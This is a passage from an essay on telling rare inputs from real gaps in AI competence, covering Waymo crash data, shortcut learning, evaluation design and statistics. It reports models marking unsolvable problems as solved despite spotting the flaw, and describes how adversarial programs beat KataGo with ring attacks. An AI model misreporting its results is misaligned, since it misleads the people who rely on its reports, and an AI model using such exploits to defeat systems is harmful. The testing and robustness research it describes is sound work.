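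How much the uncertainty in a count of three matters depends on the comparison. The standard 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Applying it to the Hunter College ratio gives a range of 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate, which is too wide to show whether the rate is lower or higher than New York's. Waymo's own table also has about three serious crashes, but 58 were expected, so the same interval gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

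Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman puts the rate for human drivers at roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which would mean two or three over the distance Waymo has driven. Koopman therefore dismissed as hype Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives, and expected the question to take about 20 years to settle. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week. Its fleet has since grown, driving about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, so the answer should come much sooner. For now, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is still right about deaths but hard to defend for injuries.

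The comparison also leaves out some crashes. Understanding AI describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's figures exclude this crash because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Both exclusions are defensible, since Waymo has driven few freeway miles and police records of human drivers' crashes don't count untouched vehicles either. But a car that stops in a bad place can cause a crash without being hit. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes reported over seven months and found that other drivers had caused most of them. Where a Waymo may have been at fault, the mistake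 was nearly always too much caution, usually stopping where it shouldn't.

The power cut hardly affects these statistics, because a stalled robotaxi that delays an ambulance doesn't count as a crash. Mileage is also a poor measure of a fleet's experience with correlated failures. Although 271 million miles is a large sample for ordinary crashes, the sample for citywide power cuts is the number of them the fleet has been through, and Waymo described its earlier experience only as "smaller outages".

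## What one failure says about ordinary performance

Waymo can cite millions of miles of driving as evidence of how its cars ordinarily perform. Most AI systems have no comparable record, so people judge them partly by the failures they hear about. A company that relies on the isolation premise says this is a mistake, because a failure is no guide to how the system usually performs. Whether the company is right depends on why the system failed. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong may be unable to add, or it may add well but have misread a badly printed 7.

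### Competence and performance

Competence is a stable ability to do a task across its ordinary variations, and performance is what a system does on one occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply it to machines as carefully as psychologists apply it to infants and animals. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the verb, while someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

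Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare longer, as if surprised. They seem to know about falling, and poor control of their hands may explain the dropped toys. Testing in a way that avoids a physical limitation can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their throats can't make the sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar.

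Firestone finds both patterns in machines. One image classifier gave a pattern of visual noise the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "stripes on a swirly background". People who had to choose from such labels tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine networks that easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers in that test, and the experimenters had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. Firestone considers this a real difference in ability.

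Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers apply the distinction to language models mostly in one direction. They readily accept that a model can pass a test without the ability, like a student who cheats, but they seldom consider that it might fail a test despite having the ability, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways this can happen:

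- The test may demand something extra. When researchers ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, it may do worse than when they simply check which sentence it finds more probable.
- The model may get too little computation. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can write out the steps.
- One learned mechanism may interfere with another. A small network can learn a general method for clock arithmetic and still give wrong answers because examples it memorised earlier get in the way.

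People tend to forgive each other's slips but treat a model's slips as proof of incompetence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias under the name "anthropofabulation". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has an ability.

This rule protects a model's reputation more than it supports a safety claim. If a chatbot can work out the right dose of a medicine but gives a wrong one because the parent mixed two languages, the child still gets the wrong dose. In a safety argument, the reason to separate competence from performance is to predict other failures. An error caused by mixed languages may recur whenever people mix languages, whereas a chatbot that can't convert pounds to kilograms will also fail parents who write only in English.

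### When a shortcut gives the right answers

Success can also mislead, and Harding and Sharadin (2024) account for this in their definition of a capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying, in their sense, doesn't require intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model told to always output 57 will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly, but it isn't adding, because it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24.

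Their running example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but may be separating vases in good condition from those in bad condition. If so, and if the forgeries he sees happen to be the battered ones, he will get every vase right until somebody hands him a forgery in perfect condition. His mistake would show that he had been judging condition all along, even when his answers were right. Such a forgery may be rare, and a defender could call it an edge case, but its rarity wouldn't be the reason Kevin got it wrong.

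Harding and Sharadin also describe the real case of BERT, an older language model. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule would accept "the lawyer resigned" as following from "the judge who knew the lawyer resigned". When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's accuracy fell.

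Ordinary testing is poor at catching shortcuts. If a shortcut and the real ability give different answers on one input in 1,000, a test of 100 randomly chosen inputs has less than a 10% chance of including one where they differ. A model that relies on the shortcut would get a perfect score on more than 90% of such tests.

### The encirclement that Go programs miss

The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo, and reported the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then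 surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, one step at a time. A natural way for it to count the liberties of a long group is for each stone to pass its neighbour a running total. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so that the same liberties are counted again. KataGo might then count 12 liberties for a ring that has six, and so fail to defend it. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. When he edited positions to break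 the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Three other Go programs misjudged rings too.

Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play they are so rare that one usually makes the Go news. Because the simple count works in more than 99.9% of cases, training did little to push the network towards a better one, and the flaw survived. The ring is an edge case by almost anyone's definition, but the flaw is in counting liberties, which matters in every game of Go.

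Attempts to repair KataGo are further evidence of a gap. Its developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu (posting as lightvector) reported that one retrained network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, so an opponent who set the trap earlier could probably still win. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against the repaired versions. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developers then added that adversary's positions to the training too, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo did 65,536 steps of search before each move.

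Tseng and colleagues also tried two repairs of their own. First they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against but lost 81% of games to a new one, which had needed less than 5% as much computation to train. KataGo was doing 512 steps of search per move in those games, which is still enough for superhuman play. Then they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, and it lost to rings too. So Wu's explanation can't be complete for every kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing only against itself and may never explore such positions.

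Most of the new attacks were rings of different shapes and sizes. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the retrained programs had learned to handle particular rings almost as if they were unrelated problems.

Ju, Wu and colleagues have since made some progress. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), they mixed transformer layers with the older kind and cut the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original research. Those games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, so the result doesn't show how the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo now also has a network based on transformers. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that this network makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That should help in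 ordinary games, but it doesn't show that the network resists attack, because Tseng's transformer was also strong in ordinary games and was still vulnerable.

We can learn a lot from the ring about how KataGo judges whether a group is safe, but very little about its results against opponents who aren't trying to exploit it. KataGo would still beat a person playing normally nearly every time. A company that calls a failure isolated should therefore say whether it is describing the system's ordinary results or its underlying judgment, because a flaw in judgment starts to affect results as soon as opponents learn about it.

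### Unlikely answers and correct definitions

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is a sensible sentence or a string of unrelated words. But *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. A model that simply shifted the letters would have shown no such difference. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on guessing likely messages, as one might expect of a system trained to predict the next word.

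This shortcut is worrying because the correct answer to an ordinary request can be improbable. For example, a user who asks for an exact copy of a contract with one strange clause needs the strange clause. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't decode at all, since guessing alone would hardly have got 13% of the improbable messages right. The researchers found it remarkable that a next-word predictor could do such tasks at all.

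Those figures are out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering, and found that it did much better, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate, and needed fewer steps, when the answer was probable. Models that can write and run code can avoid the problem on ciphers, because a short program shifts letters correctly no matter what they spell. This doesn't help with tasks that nobody can reduce to a short program.

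*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a different gap, between explaining a concept and using it. Exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns, so a student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept probably understands it. The researchers call these keystone questions. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, they can answer the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

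"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even after a correct definition they often failed to recognise examples, write new ones or edit existing ones. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

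The rhyme example is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that reads text in tokens has no direct access to the sound of words, which makes finding a rhyme harder than explaining the scheme. Having to produce the right word in a single attempt might also have made the task harder, since GPT-4o could recognise its mistake afterwards. Millière and Rathkopf would presumably want to rule out both explanations before concluding that it didn't understand rhyme. The failures in game theory are harder to explain this way, because those concepts don't depend on sound.

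Another objection is that people can also recite a definition and misapply it. The argument holds only if people do this much less often than models, or in more predictable ways. Despite both objections, a company still can't use a model's correct definition of, say, a drug interaction as evidence that the model will detect one in a patient's list of medicines.

### Counting letters

Early chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two, which was weak evidence about whether they could reason. Many people concluded that they couldn't, because a child can count the letters. The model receives the word as tokens rather than letters, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number, and it has to have learned separately which letters each number stands for. The task is a little like asking someone who learned a language entirely by ear how many r's a word has. A wrong answer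 would show that the person is unsure of the spelling, but very little about whether they can think.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a more serious dispute of the same kind. It concerns puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what should MNO become?", where the natural answer is MNQ. One group of researchers found that language models did as well as people or better on these puzzles. Other researchers then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

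The letter-counting failure was a real gap in a small ability. It affected ordinary words and mattered to anyone who wanted help with a crossword, but it was poor evidence about larger abilities. Leading models now usually count letters correctly, either by spelling the word out so that each letter gets its own token or by running a line of code. The right answer for "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the answer is all over the web and the model may have memorised it.

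### How likely was this failure either way?

These cases differ in how surprising the failure would be if the system had the ability. Write F for the failure. The evidence that F gives for a gap is the ratio

L = P(F if the system has the gap) / P(F if it has the ability).

After seeing the failure, a person should multiply their earlier odds that there is a gap by L. If L is 1, the failure is not evidence either way, however embarrassing it looks.

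The table covers four failures. All the probabilities are invented, and each row starts from a 10% chance of a gap, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Failure | Ability in question | Chance of failure with the ability | Chance of failure with the gap | L | New chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total for a clearly printed invoice | Adding | 0.5% | 25% | 50 | 85% |
| Wrong total for a smudged photo of an invoice | Adding | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 14% |
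| Early chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry" | Reasoning | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Go program loses a large ring | Judging whether groups are safe | 2% | 90% | 45 | 83% |

The two invoices produce the same wrong total, but only the clearly printed one is strong evidence that the chatbot can't add. The smudged photo may be good evidence that it reads photographs poorly, which would matter a great deal to a company whose customers photograph their receipts. The "strawberry" row would also change if the question were whether the chatbot could see letters.

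People misjudge the "strawberry" row because they use numbers that fit humans. Hardly any adult who reasons well would miscount the r's, so L would be large if a person did it. Much of what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias amounts to using human failure rates to estimate how often an able system would fail. The same habit can also lead people to overrate a model. A person who defines a concept correctly can usually apply it, so people take a correct definition from a model as stronger evidence that it can apply the concept than it is.

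The estimate should also account for mundane explanations of a single failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that reads the answer, and recommends judging a capability only across groups of similar test items. Repeated failures provide stronger evidence because their ratios multiply. Two independent wrong totals for clear invoices would give an L of 50 × 50 = 2,500 and raise the chance of a gap from 10% to more than 99%. But if one bug that drops decimal points caused both errors, the second adds almost no evidence.

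How the failure came to light matters just as much. Suppose an able chatbot gets one answer in 10,000 wrong and a chatbot with a gap gets one in 20 wrong. If someone checks a single answer at random and it is wrong, L is 500. But suppose a million people each ask a question and somebody posts a screenshot of the worst answer. Either chatbot would almost certainly give at least one wrong answer, so the existence of the screenshot has an L of about 1. Google's glue answer therefore couldn't establish how often AI Overviews were wrong. A selected failure can still be informative if it is a kind of mistake that an able system would be unlikely to make even once in a million attempts.

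Most disputes over whether a failure is isolated are about how likely a system that has the ability in question is to fail anyway. The company believes that even a capable system would have struggled with this input, and the critic disagrees. To settle this, they need experiments that show how the system does when somebody removes the smudge, breaks the ring or rewords the question, because a closer look at the one failure can't show that.

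## Tests that tell a rare input from a gap in competence

Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. The nurse's message mixed Spanish and English, and the patient's kidneys worked poorly, so the usual dose needed adjusting. The company calls this an edge case because few messages mix two languages. A critic thinks the chatbot can't adjust doses for kidney function in any language. The example is invented, but researchers already use the kinds of test that could settle the dispute.

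### Repeat the same message

Testers should start by resending the original message, perhaps 100 times. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message can get different answers. If only one dose in 100 is wrong, the original error may have been a fluke. If 35 are wrong, it wasn't, and the testers can start changing the message to see which details affect the error.

Testers should also repeat the test on another day. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 30 mechanics problems that had no solution. In three runs it correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them. About a day later, with the same prompts, it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its behaviour varied more than the first three runs had shown.

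When answers vary like this, some errors are consistent and others are scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard statistical formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. Suppose the right dose is 10 mg. One chatbot always outputs 15 mg, and another outputs 5 mg half the time and 15 mg the other half. Both have an average squared error of 25. The first chatbot's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its average answer is 10 mg.

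Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of this formula for probabilities. They took at least 30 answers per question from models released in 2025, on tasks that included coding and questions about science and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

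Scattered errors can be just as harmful. The second chatbot never gives the right dose, and a patient who gets 15 mg isn't helped by the next one getting 5 mg. Averaging several answers helps. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical when an AI acts in the world, because people usually can't reset the situation and let it try again.

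Varying answers don't show that a model has the skill, either. A student who doesn't know how to adjust a dose may guess differently each time, and a generally able model might respond to a glitch token with the same nonsense every time. Repeating a test can therefore rule out a fluke, but it can't show whether the company or the critic is right about the cause.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, a reply published by Tech Policy Press, accepts the measurements but objects to basing governance on them. Kinne worries about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually moving away from the truth. According to Kinne, the method measures whether answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with reality. This is only partly right, because Hägele and colleagues also measure bias relative to the correct answer, so a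 chatbot that always wrongly says 15 mg would show a large bias.

The correct answer comes from an answer key, which may be out of date. If doctors lower the recommended dose from 10 mg to 8 mg and nobody updates the key, a chatbot that still answers 10 mg will get a perfect score. Kinne is right that this method would miss such an error. But the article reports no measured case of a language model drifting this way, and Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem, having founded a venture that offers a method for detecting it.

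### Change one thing at a time

Testers can next remove the rare feature and keep the task by asking about the same kind of patient in plain English. They can also keep the rare feature and change the task by asking in mixed Spanish and English about a dose that needs no adjustment. Messages like the original, and a baseline of plain English messages about doses that need no adjustment, bring the total to four cells. Suppose the testers write 200 different prompts for each cell. The table shows two results they might get, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

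| Wording | Dose | Wrong doses if the gap is in adjustment | Wrong doses if the language mix is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 1% (0.3–3.6%) | 1% (0.3–3.6%) |
| Mixed | Simple | 2% (0.8–5.0%) | 30% (24–37%) |
| Ordinary | Adjusted for kidney function | 31% (25–38%) | 2% (0.8–5.0%) |
| Mixed | Adjusted for kidney function | 33% (27–40%) | 34% (28–41%) |

The two middle rows can settle the argument, but collecting more messages like the original never would, because the bottom row is almost the same in both columns. If the testers get the first result, rewriting the message in plain English hardly helps, but asking for a simple dose removes nearly all the errors. Averaged over both wordings, kidney adjustment adds 30.5 percentage points to the error rate, with an interval from 26 to 35. The language mix adds 1.5 points, with an interval from −3 to 6, so it may have a small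 effect, but the gap in competence is in dose adjustment.

The second result would support the company, because the chatbot would be adjusting doses well in plain English but getting even simple doses wrong when the languages are mixed. The company would still have to show that mixed-language messages are rare, which may not be true in a hospital with many bilingual staff. A third possible result is a high error rate in the bottom row alone. The failure would then be a corner case, because each condition is harmless without the other.

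These intervals are valid only if the 200 prompts in a cell are independent. If the testers invented ten patients and produced 20 versions of each by changing the names, the 200 prompts would provide little more information than ten, and the true uncertainty would be much larger than the intervals suggest.

Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* to separate the effect of language from problem difficulty. They wrote templates for 100 school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each, for 30,000 questions in all. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. They chose mathematics partly because its answers are the same in every language. Medical practice differs between countries, so anyone testing the hospital chatbot would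 have to make sure that the Spanish and English prompts relied on the same dosing guidance.

Yang and Wang paired each unsolvable problem with a solvable one that differed in one detail, so the task changed but the wording barely did. In one pair, the data imply that the end of a beam lifts off its support. A gauge reading agrees with this in the solvable version and contradicts it in the unsolvable one. Models that solved similar numbers of problems differed greatly at spotting the impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected only seven.

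Another kind of failure was in how models reported their answers. In their first runs, three recent Claude models failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version, and still marked the original problem as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would not. When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the old format in the same round of testing. The old format was therefore at least part of the problem, but three of the four models they retested solved fewer of the valid problems with the new one.

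### Try neighbouring inputs

The four cells compare only two kinds of dose, so testers should also change the details in small steps. Suppose a drug's dose should halve when a patient's kidney reading falls below 30. If the chatbot goes wrong only between 28 and 32, it is failing at a boundary, which is an edge case in the programmer's sense. If it also goes wrong at 25, 20 and 15, it isn't applying the adjustment.

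*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. A contrast set is a group of test items that experts make by slightly changing an existing item, usually so that the right answer changes too. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that always chooses "talks" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

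They made contrast sets for ten collections of language tasks and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower than on the original items. For sentences like those about the talks, the model got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. Ordinary test items might never have exposed this, because any particular word combination, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

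Other tests change the details of a problem but not the method needed to solve it. The best-known example, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and reported that 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions. The paper presented this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

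Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models without treating versions of the same problem as independent. They found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One small model no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write code to do the calculations, so it probably had trouble with arithmetic. With only 100 original problems, a non-significant result doesn't show that a model has no weakness, but the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion about language models in general.

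Newer studies of rewording can look more alarming than they are. In *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), one language model reworded problems and another checked that the answers hadn't changed. Phi-4, a fairly small open model, solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems as originally worded but only 38.2% in every wording. A single miss counted as failing the problem. If each problem had 20 rewordings, a model with an independent 95.5% chance of solving each version would solve all 21 versions of only about 38% of problems. Some rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity, and Thakur and colleagues did not measure whether people agreed with the automatic checks. A few of Phi-4's misses may therefore have been reasonable responses to bad questions.

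*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between a change of wording and a missing skill. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right and about 97% of the reworded ones. But when a question had an impossible premise, o4-mini and two other commercial models usually calculated an answer anyway, and recognised the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time. Those models are now old, and the newer GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems in a different set, by Yang and Wang.

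Surface changes can still cause failures in stronger models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering. The drop looks more like trouble with the input than an inability to do the tasks, but a company couldn't reasonably call typing mistakes rare.

Testers also have to check that a neighbouring question still calls for the same skill. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, after which the original method still works, from hard ones, which look just as small but require a different, harder method. In its example, models apply the old shortcut to a problem where it no longer works. A failure after a hard change may reveal a gap in competence, but the gap could be in the new method rather than the one the original problem tested.

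### Look for what past failures share

Suppose the hospital has confirmed 40 wrong doses from the chatbot. Thirty of them (75%) involved kidney adjustment, although only 5% of dose questions do. Four (10%) involved mixed languages, as do 10% of dose questions. Errors are therefore heavily concentrated in kidney adjustment but not in mixed languages. Someone who looked only at the four mixed-language errors might have seen a pattern in them. The records could still overstate the concentration in kidney adjustment if staff check kidney patients' doses more carefully and so catch more of those errors.

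A group of failures can be hard to see when nobody has labelled it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. Guessing would score 0.5. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

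The program had apparently learned in part to detect the drains used to treat collapsed lungs. Diagnosis matters most for patients without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Yet a defender of the program could have called these patients unusual, since they made up only 20% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can list and label the important groups in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also inspect the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Third, an algorithm can cluster images that the program represents similarly, and researchers can then compare the clusters' error rates. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. It helped little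 on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters contained nearly equal shares of the groups the researchers already knew about.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes errors, the affected images may not be close together in the network's representation. Hospital records don't always help either, because the information needed to define the groups is often incomplete or missing (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

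*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a similar tool for language models, an automated search that finds failures and sorts them into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which the researchers interpret as a sign that those models failed in more varied ways. But the number of clusters may partly reflect the number of failures, since the algorithm has more to sort when a model fails more often.

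*TRUE* (2026) adds an experiment. A language model proposes what a group of failures has in common. The researchers then add that feature to problems the tested model had solved, remove it from problems it had failed, and check whether the results change. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) covers robots and other autonomous machines. One language model writes difficult scenarios and a second criticises them. The researchers run the scenarios in a simulator and cluster the results to find the functional gap and the conditions that trigger it.

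A cluster's name is only a hypothesis about why its members failed. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes sorting the failures of 12 models in 11 languages into categories. One category, "collapse", seemed to dominate everywhere, but 50.1% of the failures fitted more than one category, and the researchers found that a defect in the benchmark had looked like a failure of the models. In the hospital, a cluster labelled "kidney adjustment" would be a good reason to run the four-cell test, but the label couldn't replace the test.

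### Test the repair on cases held back from it

Suppose the company retrains its chatbot on kidney adjustments for ten drugs, and errors on those drugs fall from 31% to 2%. The chatbot may have learned to adjust doses, or only what to say about those ten drugs. To find out, testers need to ask about other drugs that the company kept out of the retraining. If the error rate on those is still 29%, the gap remains. Rewording questions about the original ten wouldn't reveal this. KataGo's developers had the same problem with their repairs against ring attacks.

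Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested retraining in this way. They gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffled the order, and asked whether one person was in front of another. The rule is the same however many people are in the line. Training models on examples with correct answers did little to improve their performance on tasks left out of the training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, helped more but still left many failures.

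### Look inside, and compare with people

Developers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the cause directly. They might find that the hospital chatbot hardly uses the kidney reading when it calculates a dose, which would be strong evidence against the company's explanation.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that open models did worse on a mathematics problem when they had just solved several unrelated ones in the same reply. They then measured the models' attention, meaning how strongly each step of the calculation draws on each earlier piece of text, and concluded that the earlier work was interfering. That fits the drop in accuracy, but attention to the earlier work doesn't prove that it caused the errors. A stronger test would be to block the models' access to the earlier work and check whether their accuracy recovered.

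Reading the failed answers can also help, even without access to the model's internals. In the main part of their benchmark, Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 ways and told the models how to unscramble it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the altered prompts well, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them. The benchmark scores a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the problem.

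Comparing the chatbot with pharmacists can show whether the questions are at fault. The pharmacists should see the same messages and have the same time limit and reference books. If they also get a third of the adjusted doses wrong, the messages may leave out something essential, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The task may also simply be hard, in which case the chatbot's errors would be easier to understand but just as dangerous for patients.

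Gardner and colleagues ran this check on four of their contrast sets by taking the tests themselves. The changed film reviews were not much harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the changed versions, while the model fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a reading task, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop may have come from harder questions.

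### The choice of variations is a theory of the skill

The hospital's testers varied language and kidney function because the company and the critic had argued about those two things. But a message about a kidney patient also tends to be longer and contain more numbers. If the chatbot's weakness is keeping track of several numbers, the four cells could produce the first result in the table, and the testers would wrongly blame dose adjustment. GSM-Symbolic had a similar problem with its larger numbers. The testers could check for this by adding irrelevant numbers to messages about simple doses, but only if someone thinks of that explanation first.

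Good test results are evidence of competence only within the range tested. With its reasoning effort set high, GPT-5.4 correctly answered more than 99% of Jiang and Zhai's questions about lines of up to 1,024 people, in each of two equivalent wordings. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% in one wording and 65% in the other. That test also presented the statements differently, so length alone may not explain the drop. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for contrast sets, which can show that a model lacks a skill but can't confirm that the model has it.

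The four-cell test also treats "rare input" and "gap in competence" as alternatives, although a failure can be both, as KataGo's ring probably is. The chatbot's failure could be both too. Suppose it judges kidney function from a single blood test without allowing for how much muscle a patient has. That works for most people but can make the kidneys of someone with very little muscle look healthier than they are. A four-cell test comparing ordinary patients with very frail ones would suggest that the problem is a rare kind of patient, as the company would hope. But the chatbot would be using the same faulty rule for everyone, and testers would probably discover this only by finding out how it calculates the dose.

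## Robotaxi recalls and whether a fix settles the matter

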